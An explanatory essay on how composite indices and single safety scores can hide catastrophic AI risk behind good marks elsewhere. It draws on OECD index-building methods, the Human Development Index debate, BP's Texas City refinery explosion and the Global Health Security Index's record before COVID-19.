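# How combining different AI risks in one score can hide work on catastrophic risk

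## How a single score can hide one kind of risk

People use indices, leaderboards, surveys and audits to judge how well companies and governments handle the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). Many of these measures group fairness, privacy, misuse and catastrophic risk under one heading, such as "AI safety" or "responsible AI". Some also combine them into a composite score, a single number or letter grade computed from several separate measurements.

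A composite score is convenient but can mislead. A company might earn a good one while doing very little about the risk of a disaster that kills millions, because good marks in other areas raise the score or because nobody measured its work on disasters at all. When does this happen, and what does it encourage companies and governments to do? The same question came up earlier in industrial safety, pandemic preparedness, and ESG ratings, which grade companies on environmental, social and governance qualities together. Raters often disagree about the same company's ESG grade.

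### Four labels that overlap

Fairness problems include a hiring program that marks down applicants from one ethnic group. Privacy problems include a chatbot that gives out a stranger's home address it learned in training. Misuse is harm that people do on purpose with an AI system, such as cloning a voice to empty a pensioner's bank account. Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on a very large scale, such as mass deaths from a pandemic that someone designed with an AI system's help.

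Fairness and privacy refer to kinds of harm, misuse to a way that harm comes about, and "catastrophic" to the size of the harm, so these labels can overlap. The voice fraud and the pandemic are both misuse, but only the pandemic is catastrophic, and most misuse is much more like the fraud. Catastrophe can also happen without misuse, through loss of control, which means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system.

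*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts risks separately by cause and by severity. The causes are misuse, misalignment (a system pursues goals that conflict with what people wanted) and systemic effects of AI on economies and politics. The severity scale runs from individual and local harms, such as biased hiring and leaked personal data, through catastrophic harms, which affect roughly a tenth of the world's population, to existential harms, from which humanity never recovers. (Laws that use the word "catastrophic" set far lower thresholds.) Privacy risks can also be catastrophic on this scale, as when AI surveillance helps a regime control hundreds of millions of people.

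The overlap causes a problem when an evaluator has to put a test under one heading. For example, a test of whether a model will help make a biological weapon fits under both misuse and catastrophic risk. If the evaluator puts it under misuse, with fifteen tests for scams and hate speech, a model can fail the weapons test and still get a high misuse grade, so the failure is hidden even before anyone computes a total.

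### Building a composite score

The standard guide to building a combined score is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD (an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich democracies) and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It sets out ten steps. Four choices that the builder makes during these steps largely determine how visible catastrophic risk is in the final score.

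The builder of a score first chooses indicators, the individual items the score measures. The OECD advises choosing them based on what is desirable to measure rather than what data are available, though this advice is hard to follow. Builders of larger indices usually group the indicators into domains and grade each domain before calculating the overall score.

Next, the indicators have to go on a common scale, since nobody can add a count of staff to a percentage of blocked prompts. A popular method is min-max scaling:

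$$x = \frac{X - X_{\min}}{X_{\max} - X_{\min}}$$

Here $X$ is the raw value, and $X_{\min}$ and $X_{\max}$ are usually the worst and best values that anyone in the group achieved. The best performer gets 1 (or 100) and the worst gets 0. Suppose experts agree on twenty precautions against catastrophe, and four companies have taken one, two, three and four of them. Min-max scaling gives the companies 0, 33, 67 and 100, so a company that skipped sixteen of the twenty precautions gets a perfect score. Scoring each company against the full list would give 5, 10, 15 and 20.

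The OECD calls the weights in an index value judgements whatever method produces them, and this includes equal weights. Weighting every indicator equally can also give subjects unequal weight without anyone intending it. If an index has twenty-four equally weighted indicators and two of them concern catastrophic risk, that subject carries about 8 per cent of the total simply because the builder found more indicators for other subjects. The choice of weights can change rankings. When the OECD recomputed a technology index for 23 countries, South Korea came fifth with equal weights and second when experts set the weights by comparing indicators two at a time, though Finland came first either way.

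The OECD says ordinary voters are the right "experts" to set the weights at the top level of an index, where economic, social and environmental totals are combined. Specialists can judge which privacy test is better, but they have no special standing to decide how much privacy should count relative to pandemic risk.

The last of the four choices is how to combine the components. Write $x_1, \dots, x_k$ for a company's component scores and $w_1, \dots, w_k$ for the weights, which add up to 1. Three formulas cover most of the options:

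$$\text{arithmetic mean} = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_kx_k$$

$$\text{geometric mean} = x_1^{w_1} \times x_2^{w_2} \times \dots \times x_k^{w_k}$$

$$\text{minimum} = \min(x_1, x_2, \dots, x_k)$$

The arithmetic mean is the ordinary weighted average. The geometric mean multiplies scores instead of adding them, so one very low score lowers the result much more. The minimum is the lowest score, and reporting it instead of an average is called worst-case aggregation.

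Take two invented companies and give the four subjects equal weight.

| | Fairness | Privacy | Misuse | Catastrophic risk | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 90 | 90 | 90 | 20 | 72.5 | 61.8 | 20 |
| Company B | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

The arithmetic mean puts A first. The other two formulas put B first. Nothing about the companies has changed between the columns.

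A ranks first under the arithmetic mean because a high result on one component offsets a low result on another, which the technical literature calls compensability. Offsetting also affects how much each improvement raises the total. Under the arithmetic mean, A gains 2.5 points by raising either its catastrophic-risk score from 20 to 30 or its fairness score from 90 to 100. Under the geometric mean, the work on catastrophic risk adds 6.6 points and the work on fairness adds 1.6. Under the minimum, the work on catastrophic risk adds 10 points and the work on fairness adds none. A manager whose bonus depends on the total will notice this, and people tend to put effort into what is measured, as happened at the Texas City oil refinery.

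The geometric mean does not solve the problem, because the ranking still depends on the weights. B overtakes A once catastrophic risk carries more than about 29 per cent of the weight with the arithmetic mean, or about 17 per cent with the geometric mean. An index that gave catastrophic risk a tenth of the weight would therefore rank A first even with the stricter geometric mean.

The minimum doesn't have this loophole, but it has other drawbacks. B could raise three of its scores from 70 to 100 without changing its overall score, and one badly designed test can determine a company's whole grade. Still, the OECD says neither kind of mean is suitable if the analyst has decided that a gain in one dimension cannot make up for a loss in another. That condition often seems to hold for AI risks, since fair hiring decisions do not make up for deaths in a pandemic.

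### Every formula sets a rate of exchange

Any formula that combines two goods in one number also fixes how much of one makes up for losing some of the other. Martin Ravallion, an economist who directed research at the World Bank, pressed this point against one of the best-known composite scores in the world. Economists call the rate the marginal rate of substitution. Under the arithmetic mean it is just the ratio of the weights, so with equal weights a point on catastrophic risk always trades for a point on fairness. Under the geometric mean it depends on the scores as well. For small changes, one point on component $i$ is worth

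$$\frac{w_i}{w_j} \times \frac{x_j}{x_i}$$

points on component $j$. At company A, a point on catastrophic risk is worth 90/20, or 4.5 points on fairness. At company B it is worth one.

Ravallion criticized the Human Development Index, which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published since 1990. The index combines each country's life expectancy, schooling and income per person. Until 2010 it used an arithmetic mean, and critics complained for years that this let a rise in income cancel out a failure in health. UNDP then switched to the geometric mean.

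Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, then calculated how much extra income per person would offset the loss of one year of life expectancy in each country's score under the new formula. The amount was about $9,000 a year in the richest countries and $0.51 in Zimbabwe. A policy that raised Zimbabwe's average income by 52 cents a year and shortened life expectancy by a year would therefore have raised its score. The richest country's figure was more than 17,000 times the poorest country's, although its income was only 460 times as high.

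The reform made offsetting harder, but it still led to this result because Zimbabwe's income was just above the $163 floor that UNDP used for scaling. Its income component was therefore close to zero, and under a geometric mean, a small gain in a component near zero raises the score a lot. Ravallion found that the switch of formula caused most of the effect, though different floors and ceilings would have reduced it.

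A geometric mean may fail to protect work on catastrophic risk because it is most sensitive to the lowest component, which need not be the most important one. A company that scores 5 on fairness and 70 on everything else could raise fairness to 6, let its catastrophic risk score fall from 70 to 59, and still increase its total score.

UNDP did not accept the criticism. In *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*, Francisco Rodríguez, who led research at the office behind the index, argued that Ravallion had misread what the number measures. He wrote that the index measures capabilities, meaning people's real opportunities to live in ways they have reason to value, rather than welfare, so its rates are not prices on human life. A little money adds a lot to those opportunities in a very poor country and almost nothing in a rich one, which is why the ratio looks so large. He also defended the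 new formula by arguing that a country that has just gone through an HIV epidemic should care more about health than it did before. The old formula could not reflect this because it gave a gain in health the same value at every level.

His colleagues Klugman and Kovacevic (2011), in *Measuring Wellbeing*, gave the more formal case. They placed the geometric mean between the arithmetic mean, where components replace each other freely, and the minimum (the Leontief function), where they do not replace each other at all. They thought partial replacement was right, because more education helps a person with a disability to communicate, but schooling is of little use to someone who is starving. They conceded that the whole score falls to zero when one component is at the bottom of its scale. They also argued that multiplying one component's scale by a constant leaves rankings by geometric mean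 unchanged but can reverse rankings by arithmetic mean. For example, if the catastrophic-risk scale for companies A and B ran to 125 instead of 100, A's 20 would become 25 and B's 70 would become 87.5, and B would overtake A on the arithmetic mean, 74.4 to 73.8.

Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, had already answered Rodríguez. He asked why UNDP had changed the formula at all if the rates do not matter, since how freely one component replaces another is a fact about the rates. He also pointed to an existing index, by the economist Satya Chakravarty, that limits offsetting without the odd valuations. But Zambrano (2017), in *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution*, found that Chakravarty's indices give more sensible rates than UNDP's index but less sensible rankings, and showed how to build an index without the assumptions behind both faults. Fleurbaey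 (2019), in *On Human Development Indicators*, still defended a formula in which the dimensions partly depend on each other, arguing that balanced development matters in itself.

Rodríguez could fairly dismiss the "price of a year of life" because UNDP had named one thing, capabilities, to which income and health both contribute. Anyone defending an AI index in the same way would have to name the one thing to which fairness and catastrophic risk both contribute, and "responsible AI" is more a label than an answer. In *Mashup Indices of Development*, Ravallion (2011) uses the term "mashup indices" for composites where theory and established practice give little or no guidance on the design. He contrasts them with gross domestic product, where market prices supply the weights. No market sets a rate of exchange between biased lending and pandemics, so whoever builds the index sets it, often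 without writing it down. Readers will not work it out for themselves either. In *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, Ravallion (2012) expected that most users would never realise how far the 2010 reform had cut the weight on long life in poor countries.

### Stated weight and actual influence

When an index gives catastrophic risk a quarter of the stated weight, catastrophic risk usually does not determine a quarter of the ranking. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) shows why. The stated weight is the share that the formula assigns to a component, but the component's influence on the ranking also depends on how widely the scores vary and how the components' scores correlate with one another.

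They measure influence with a ratio that the statistician Karl Pearson introduced in 1905:

$$S_i = \frac{V\big(E(y \mid x_i)\big)}{V(y)}$$

Here $y$ is the total score, $x_i$ is one component, $E(y \mid x_i)$ is the average total among those with a given mark on that component, and $V$ is variance, a measure of spread. $S_i$ is the fraction of the variance in total scores that would disappear, on average, if everyone had the same mark on component $i$. When the total and the component are related by a straight line, $S_i$ is their squared correlation.

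Paruolo and his co-authors illustrate this with a university dean who weights publications, teaching and administrative work equally. If publication scores vary much more than the others (a variance of 7 against 1) and the three are unrelated, publications account for 78 per cent of the spread in totals, and teaching and administration for about 11 per cent each. If the dean rescales all three to the same spread, but teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, each of those two has about three times the influence of publications, even though the formula still gives every component a weight of one third.

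The same thing happens in published indices. The stated weights in the 2009 Human Development Index ran from 11 to 33 per cent, yet Paruolo and colleagues found that all four indicators had almost the same influence, each around 80 per cent. (The shares can add up to more than 100 because the indicators rise and fall together.) They wrote that the weights in such a case are "little more than cosmetic". The Sustainable Society Index came out worst of the six they examined. Two of its five parts, on the use of resources and on a sustainable world, each had a stated weight of two sevenths. Holding the resources part fixed would have removed about two thirds of the spread in totals, while holding the other fixed would have removed less than a tenth. Higher scores on some parts tended to go with lower scores on others. The 2010 Human Development Index passed this test easily, but Ravallion strongly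 criticised the exchange rates in that year's index, so a score can do well on influence and badly on trade-offs.

The same calculation applies to a hypothetical score for AI companies in which four unrelated domains carry 25 per cent each. The companies differ a good deal on fairness, privacy and misuse, with a standard deviation of 15 points in each. They all do about equally little on catastrophic risk, with a standard deviation of 3. The influence of catastrophic risk on the ranking is then $3^2/(3 \times 15^2 + 3^2)$, or 1.3 per cent. The low marks reduce every total by nearly the same amount, so a reader who looks only at the ranking will not see how little the companies do on catastrophic risk.

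The builder could try to fix this by raising the weight on catastrophic risk. In this example, catastrophic risk would need 62.5 per cent of the stated weight to have the same influence as each of the other domains, and the top of the table would then depend on differences of two or three points that may be noise. Often changing the weights can't fix the problem. Paruolo and colleagues looked for weights that would give each part its stated importance in five indices, and in four of them the solution required negative weights, which would lower a country's or university's score for doing well. The journal version of *Ratings and Rankings* (2013) advises developers to tell users how much influence each part actually has, and not to add parts together when they trade off strongly against each other.

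### Offset, left out, or replaced by a proxy

A risk can disappear from a measure through offsetting, but also because the builder leaves it out or replaces it with a proxy that is easier to measure and keeps the original label. These problems need different remedies, and people who argue about formulas tend to forget that a formula can only use the measurements it is given.

Company A scored 90, 90, 90 and 20, with the 20 for catastrophic risk. If the builder leaves out catastrophic risk because there isn't enough data, A scores 90 and B scores 70 under all three formulas. Even the minimum leaves out A's 20, because it includes only the risks that someone measured.

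Using a proxy can produce a result that is just as bad and harder to spot. Suppose the builder gives marks for having a published policy on catastrophic risk. A has a decent policy and gets 80, while B has a better one and gets 100. A now leads 87.5 to 77.5 on the arithmetic mean, by a similar margin on the geometric mean, and 80 to 70 on the minimum. Publishing a score profile, which lists the component scores side by side without a total, would prevent offsetting but would not help here, because the profile would show a respectable 80 for A under "catastrophic risk".

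The OECD accepts proxies when better data are missing, such as counting employees who have access to a computer when nobody knows how many use one. It asks people building a score to check each proxy against what it stands for, as far as the data permit. It also warns against confusing inputs, such as research spending, with outputs, such as new products. Safety policies, teams and budgets are also inputs.

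Catastrophic risk is especially vulnerable to these problems, partly because catastrophes are rare. When a lending model discriminates, someone who is turned down complains and perhaps calls a journalist, and people start to doubt a flattering overall grade. But a company with weak protection against a catastrophe can go for years without any event that makes people doubt its grade, so offsetting can continue unnoticed.

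Because catastrophes are rare, there are also few outcomes to count. Grey and Segerie cite a public database of more than a thousand real incidents in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did, including car crashes, biased decisions and privacy violations. No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe on the scale they describe, so someone building a score from recorded harm will find plenty of data for the other domains and none for catastrophic risk. Giving more weight to the better data makes this problem worse because, as the OECD notes, it favours whatever is readily available and penalises what is hard to measure. Waiting for outcomes is also a poor plan because, as Grey and Segerie point out, nobody is left in a position to learn from an existential failure.

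Much of the evidence that does exist is held inside the companies, including results of dangerous-capability tests, security arrangements, and records of what staff did when a model misbehaved. Outsiders see only what a company chooses to release, and the gaps this leaves are rarely random. A standard example in statistics is the household survey, where people with high incomes are less likely to report them, so whether an answer is missing depends on the income being measured. A company with an alarming test result has a similar reason not to publish it. The builder of an index can score the missing evidence as zero, drop the indicator, or fill in an estimate, and each choice changes the total. The builder can also rely instead on what every company publishes, which is mostly documents.

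## The Texas City refinery: one safety figure for two kinds of accident

An oil refinery is a well-documented example of using a proxy for the risk of disaster. On 23 March 2005, explosions and fires at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people, injured 180 and cost more than $1.5 billion. Eight months earlier, the refinery's managers had told a senior BP executive that their injury rate was their best ever.

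The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) reconstructed the disaster in *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). While restarting a unit after maintenance, operators pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without letting any out. The level indicator showed the liquid falling while the tower was overfilling, and a backup alarm did not go off. Liquid flowed over the top, forced open the relief valves and shot out of a 113-foot stack that had no flare to burn it off. It evaporated into a cloud, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. All 15 people killed were contractors working in or near trailers, some of which BP had placed within about 120 feet of the stack.

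The explosion followed many warnings. Flammable material had escaped from the same stack in eight serious incidents, and managers knew before the restart that three of the unit's instruments and valves were faulty. In 2002, after more than 80 leaks in two years, an internal study warned of a possible major accident. The site's safety plan for 2005, dated eight days before the explosion, warned that the refinery would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months".

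### Personal safety and process safety

At the CSB's urging, BP appointed an outside panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine safety at its five American refineries. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel, looked at how BP managed two kinds of safety. It did not try to establish what caused the explosion.

Personal safety covers accidents such as slips, falls and vehicle crashes, which mostly hurt one worker at a time. Process safety covers leaks, fires and explosions, which can kill many people at once, including people who live nearby. Gloves, handrails and seat belts prevent many personal injuries, but they do nothing about a corroded pipe or a broken alarm. A refinery can therefore be good at one kind of safety and bad at the other, as the 2002 study found at Texas City, where personal safety was excellent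 but equipment, training and leadership were not.

Personal injuries are common enough to give a usable figure every year. The standard American measure is the recordable injury rate:

$$\text{injury rate} = \frac{\text{recordable injuries and illnesses} \times 200{,}000}{\text{hours worked}}$$

In a year, 100 full-time employees work 200,000 hours, so a rate of 1 means one injury or illness per 100 workers. The official rate leaves out deaths. BP included them but counted a death the same as an injury. At a site with 2,000 full-time workers, one death would add 0.05 to the rate, and having one fewer broken wrist would offset that increase.

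### What BP counted and what it paid for

The injury rate at Texas City was improving while process safety was getting worse. Managers reported the "best ever" rate in July 2004. On 17 March 2005, six days before the explosion, the head of the refinery told supervisors that the year's safety performance so far might again be the best ever. Between those two statements, two workers died from burns, bringing the site's deaths in 2004 to three, and a ruptured pipe caused a fire that did $30 million of damage. The number of leaks and other releases rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004.

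A BP vice-president told the CSB that senior managers had considered stepping in at Texas City but held off because injuries had fallen. The Baker Panel found the same mistake across BP's American refineries, where improving injury rates had given the company false confidence that process safety was acceptable. The panel added that other companies had made this mistake too.

Averaging made problems at individual refineries harder for senior managers to notice. Staff combined the refineries' reports into one for the whole division, which no longer showed results for each refinery. In a 2004 report to BP's chief executive, the division described real progress on safety without mentioning the three deaths at Texas City. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which regulates workplace safety in the United States, similarly concentrated its inspections on sites with high injury rates.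 The CSB concluded that this drew attention away from rarer disasters.

The injury rate also affected pay. Under the bonus plan at Texas City, 50 per cent of the bonus depended on controlling costs and 10 per cent on safety, and in 2003 and 2004 the injury rate was the only safety measure. Managers' individual contracts used more safety measures, including deaths, days off work and vehicle accidents. But health, safety and the environment together usually made up less than 20 per cent of the weighting, and none of that was for process safety. BP raised the site's bonuses even after the three deaths in 2004.

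BP relied on one narrow indicator and assumed that it covered both kinds of accident. It did not average a bad process safety score with a good injury score, as a composite score would, so the case is weak evidence on whether an arithmetic or a geometric mean is better. It does show why changing the weights may not help. Tripling the safety share of the bonus from 10 to 30 per cent would have tripled the reward for preventing falls and cuts, but added no reward for keeping pipes sound.

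People at BP had measured the risk of a major accident, but their measurements did not count towards anyone's bonus. Texas City had a process safety manager and four coordinators, who tracked equipment inspections, tests of relief valves and unfinished safety work. In August 2004 the manager showed colleagues that the site accounted for more than 90 per cent of BP's refining losses from process accidents that year, and warned that such accidents were easy to ignore because they were rare. After accidents at BP's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland in 2000, British regulators had also told the company that injury figures were a poor guide to the risk of a major accident.

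### Paying for the task that is easy to measure

*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) developed the standard economic model of this problem. In the model, an employer pays someone who divides effort between several tasks, some easier to measure than others. Holmstrom and Milgrom used it to study what happens when the employer increases the reward for the task it can measure.

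A simplified version needs only two tasks. A refinery manager puts effort $a$ into personal safety and effort $b$ into process safety. Each unit of $a$ earns a reward $p$, because it improves the injury rate and so the bonus. Each unit of $b$ is worth $q$ to the manager for reasons other than the bonus, such as conscience or professional pride. Effort is also tiring, takes time and uses up the budget. The manager chooses $a$ and $b$ to make this as large as possible:

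$$pa + qb - \tfrac{1}{2}a^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}b^2 - kab$$

The number $k$, which lies between −1 and 1, measures how much the two tasks compete. If $k$ is positive, work on one makes work on the other more costly. If it is negative, work on one makes the other easier. Setting the derivatives to zero gives $p = a + kb$ and $q = b + ka$, and solving these gives

$$a = \frac{p - kq}{1 - k^2}, \qquad b = \frac{q - kp}{1 - k^2}$$

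as long as neither comes out negative. The second formula contains the main result. When $k$ is positive, a larger reward $p$ for personal safety reduces $b$, the effort on process safety. With $q$ fixed at 10, the numbers are:

| Reward for personal safety ($p$) | Personal safety effort, tasks compete ($k = 0.5$) | Process safety effort, tasks compete ($k = 0.5$) | Process safety effort, tasks independent ($k = 0$) | Process safety effort, tasks help each other ($k = -0.5$) |
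|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 10 | 20 |
| 15 | 13.3 | 3.3 | 10 | 23.3 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 10 | 26.7 |

When the tasks compete, doubling the reward triples the effort on personal safety and ends all work on process safety. An executive who looks only at injuries would think the bonus had worked very well.

The result depends most on the assumption that the tasks compete, because the last two columns show that when they don't, a stronger reward does no harm and may help. It also assumes that the employer can't or won't reward the second task, and that the manager cares about the reward. If the employer can measure process safety reasonably well, it can reward that too. The employer can also give the two tasks to different people with separate budgets, so that they no longer compete for one manager's time and money.

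Holmstrom and Milgrom used their model to explain why employers sometimes pay a fixed wage even when they have good, objective measures of output and workers who respond strongly to incentives. A bonus tied to the measurable part of the job could lead workers to neglect the rest, and the harm from that neglect could outweigh the gain. The same concern applies to executive pay tied to ESG scores.

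### How well the model fits Texas City

Consultants who surveyed the refinery's staff in late 2004 found that managers watched individual safety more closely because it affected how they were judged while they were in the job. Neglected equipment might not fail until someone else was in charge. Workers thought managers were "too worried about seat belts" and not worried enough about catastrophic accidents.

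Texas City's record also roughly tests the model. The refinery completed 95 per cent of its listed process safety tasks in 2002 but only 79 per cent in 2004, against a target of 90. The process safety manager told colleagues that the figure had fallen since it was dropped from the bonus formula in 2003. This suggests that the model is right, but it is one indicator over two years, at a refinery that was also under budget pressure and often changing leaders. The CSB found that staff often ticked off safety steps they had not carried out, so some of the tasks counted in the original 95 per cent may not have been done.

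Other evidence fits less well. Cost control counted five times as much as safety in the bonus, so if managers neglected maintenance to raise their bonuses, they were more likely trying to save money than to prevent falls. Much of the neglect also predated BP's bonus plan. Capital spending at the refinery fell by 84 per cent between 1992 and 2000, mostly under its previous owner, Amoco. It also isn't clear that personal safety and process safety competed much. The consultants thought that when managers tolerated dangerous equipment, workers became more willing to take personal risks. In the model, that would make $k$ negative.

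BP's other refineries give a rough comparison. The Baker Panel wrote that BP had historically set no process safety targets in its refining contracts or bonus plans (the Texas City manager's remark suggests at least one exception). Yet in the panel's survey, 83 per cent of employees in the relevant jobs at Cherry Point, in Washington state, agreed that short-term financial goals did not compromise process safety there, compared with 56 per cent at Texas City. The survey came after the explosion and recorded opinions rather than accidents, but such a large gap suggests that pay was only part of the reason for Texas City's safety problems.

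There is stronger evidence that the injury rate misled executives than that it diverted managers' effort. Executives knew about the deaths and fires but decided not to intervene because injuries were down. They could have made the same decision even if nobody's bonus had depended on the injury rate.

### Separate indicators for process safety

The Baker Panel recommended that BP use a separate set of indicators for process safety, including lagging indicators, which count past failures such as leaks, and leading indicators, which show whether precautions are in place and working. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) gives an example that would have suited Texas City, which is the share of the plant's running time that equipment spends broken.

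The CSB asked the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's trade association, and the United Steelworkers union to lead work on a common standard, as the CSB's *Status Change Summary* records. The resulting standard, API's *Recommended Practice 754*, came out in 2010 and reached its third edition in 2021. It sorts indicators into four tiers, which the last column of this table applies to the CSB's findings at Texas City.

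| Tier | What it covers | Intended use | Example from Texas City before the explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with serious consequences | Public reporting | The pipe rupture and $30 million fire of March 2004 |
| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences | Public reporting | Some of the 607 releases in 2004 |
| 3 | Events that put safety systems under strain | Internal | In over three-quarters of the tower's startups in five years, liquid rose above the range of the level gauge |
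| 4 | How well people maintain equipment and follow procedures | Internal | Completion of process safety tasks at 79 per cent |

Separate tiers would have made it much harder to mistake a low injury rate for good process safety. They also keep small and large events apart, although the 2016 second edition added an optional way to weight events by severity, according to *Process Safety Metrics* by CCPS, an industry body for chemical process safety. Tiers 1 and 2 are suitable for public reporting, but outsiders still miss most of the early warnings, which are in tiers 3 and 4 and meant for use inside each plant.

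Collecting the figures also takes work. When the operations manager at Texas City drew up her own list of process safety measures in 2005, she and her staff had to phone and email the heads of individual units to get the numbers. Counts of leaks also depend on people reporting them. Three of the eight earlier incidents at the stack appeared in no BP database, and according to the site's own safety plan, staff held back reports because they feared the consequences. A bonus for fewer reported leaks could give them another reason not to report.

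Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who studies industrial disasters, has been one of the main critics of how companies use these indicators. He accepts the distinction between personal and process safety. His earlier research on the gas plant at Longford, Australia, where an explosion killed two workers in 1998, found that the plant had an impeccable injury record but poor control of major hazards, according to a summary by Psych Safety, *Thinking About Process Safety Indicators*. He questions the terms "leading" and "lagging" indicators. *Thinking about process safety indicators* (Hopkins, 2009) found that neither the Baker Panel nor Britain's Health and Safety Executive, in *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), used them consistently. The terms are hard to apply to a small leak, which is a failure that has already happened but may also be a warning of a larger one. A company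 could collect many "leading" indicators and still learn little about whether its main safeguards work.

Even a set of process safety indicators can miss the worst risk at a particular site. In April 2010 a blowout, an uncontrolled escape of oil and gas from a well, destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico and killed 11 people. BP was again the operator. At a hearing two years later, the CSB pointed out similarities with Texas City and reminded offshore companies that process safety mattered more than injury statistics (*CSB Renews Push for Process Safety Focus*, Occupational Health & Safety, 2012). But better refinery indicators would not have been enough, because drillers need measures of their own, such as how often oil or gas unexpectedly pushes into a well (a "kick"). In *Safety Indicators for Offshore Drilling*, a working paper for the CSB's inquiry, Hopkins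 observed that work on process safety indicators had not focused on blowouts. Without drilling measures, a good process safety record could mislead people about blowouts just as the injury rate misled BP about explosions.

Major accidents are so rare that it is also hard to test whether good process safety indicators predict fewer of them. Suppose 100 refineries have one major accident per century each, on average, and the half with worse indicators has twice the risk of the other half. Ten years of records would contain about ten accidents, perhaps seven in the worse half and three in the better one. Even if the indicators were worthless, the half with worse indicators would have at least seven of ten accidents by chance about one time in six. Researchers could instead count smaller leaks, which are much more common, but they would then need evidence that the plants with the most small leaks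 are also the most likely to explode.

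## The Global Health Security Index before COVID-19

Severe pandemics are rare too, but each one reaches almost every country, so researchers can compare many countries' readiness scores with their outcomes. In October 2019 two American organisations published the Global Health Security Index, which ranks 195 countries on how well they could prevent and handle disease outbreaks. COVID-19 appeared in China before the end of the year.

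The two organisations were the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. The Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company, collected the data. *Building Collective Action and Accountability* (Cameron, Nuzzo and colleagues, 2019) reported that the average country scored 40.2 out of 100 and that no country was fully prepared.

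### How the index worked

The researchers answered 140 questions about each country. Most had a yes-or-no answer, to leave less room for judgement. The researchers combined the answers into 34 indicators and then into six domains, and a panel of experts set the weights. The overall score was a weighted arithmetic mean, so a high score in one domain could offset a low score in another. The table shows the top two countries, with New Zealand for comparison.

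| Domain | Stated weight | United States | United Kingdom | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing the emergence or release of pathogens | 16.3% | 83.1 | 68.3 | 55.0 |
| Early detection and reporting | 19.2% | 98.2 | 87.3 | 36.7 |
| Rapid response | 19.2% | 79.7 | 91.9 | 58.1 |
| Health system | 16.7% | 73.8 | 59.8 | 45.2 |
| International norms and financing | 15.8% | 85.3 | 81.2 | 59.4 |
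| Risk environment (politics, society, infrastructure) | 12.8% | 78.2 | 74.7 | 77.2 |
| **Overall score** | | **83.5** | **77.9** | **54.0** |
| **Rank** | | **1** | **2** | **35** |

Some countries ranked high despite large gaps. Belgium ranked 19th despite scoring zero for emergency planning, for communicating risks to the public and for exchanging data between human and animal health services. By mid-May 2020, it had the most reported COVID-19 deaths per person among the rich countries in an early comparison. However, countries counted deaths differently, and a single case is weak evidence.

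The researchers gave credit only for what they could find in public sources. They marked some countries "no" on laboratory testing even though those countries could probably run the tests, because nothing public confirmed it. They sent every government its answers to check, but only 16 of the 195 replied. Of the outside measures the team compared with the overall score, a United Nations rating of governments' online services matched most closely, with a correlation of 0.78, compared with only 0.44 for income per person. Cameron and colleagues thought the reliance on public information probably explained the close match with online services. They defended the rule by arguing that neighbouring countries need to know about each other's weaknesses, but it meant the score partly measured how well a government published documents online.

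### The weight of catastrophic risk

The index also covered what its makers call global catastrophic biological risks, meaning events of unprecedented scale that could do lasting damage to civilisation. They listed 21 of the 85 subindicators (the level below indicators) as particularly relevant to these risks. Those 21 carried about a quarter of the total weight, assuming subindicators within the same indicator counted equally. More than half of them, such as having a national emergency plan, are just as useful against ordinary outbreaks.

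Three indicators dealt specifically with stolen, escaped or engineered pathogens: biosecurity (keeping dangerous organisms away from people who would misuse them), biosafety (preventing laboratory accidents) and oversight of dual-use research (research that could help an attacker as well as a doctor). Together they made up 7.6 per cent of the total score. Oversight of dual-use research made up 2.3 per cent, less than the 3.2 per cent for vaccination rates.

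The actual influence of dual-use research on the ranking was probably even smaller. About 95 per cent of countries scored zero for overseeing it, and no country required companies that sell custom-made DNA to screen what their customers were buying. Doing nothing about either problem therefore barely lowered a country's rank. Cameron and colleagues did, however, publish these results separately and list them among their main findings.

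### Comparing the scores with what happened

The first comparisons with pandemic outcomes did not support the index. In *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*, Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues (2020) ranked 36 OECD members on reported cases per person, reported deaths per person, tests per person and the share of known patients who had recovered, using data up to 15 May 2020. They then averaged the four ranks. Countries that had scored well on the index tended to do worse in the pandemic, with a rank correlation of −0.41. In the combined pandemic ranking, New Zealand came first, the United States 32nd and the United Kingdom 35th.

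The measure Abbey and colleagues used was also a composite score, and not a very good one. Recoveries made up a quarter of it, yet the recovery rate was 124 per cent in New Zealand and 0.39 per cent in Norway, which suggests that Norway was hardly counting recoveries at all. They also did not adjust for population age or unrecorded deaths.

Another early study, *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, compared countries' scores with how quickly they detected the virus and how many deaths they reported. It measured detection as the number of days from 31 December 2019 to a country's first confirmed case, for cases found by 20 February 2020, and deaths as reported deaths per million up to that summer. Countries with high index scores did not detect the virus sooner and, if anything, had slightly more deaths (a correlation of 0.31). Scores from the Joint External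 Evaluation, a review of countries' readiness run by the World Health Organization (WHO), predicted these outcomes no better.

*Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* reports that, by 2022, most published attempts to evaluate the index had found that it failed its first real test, the COVID-19 pandemic. The criticism had reached policymakers by 2020, when the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, an international watchdog, cited such results in its report (Stoto, 2023).

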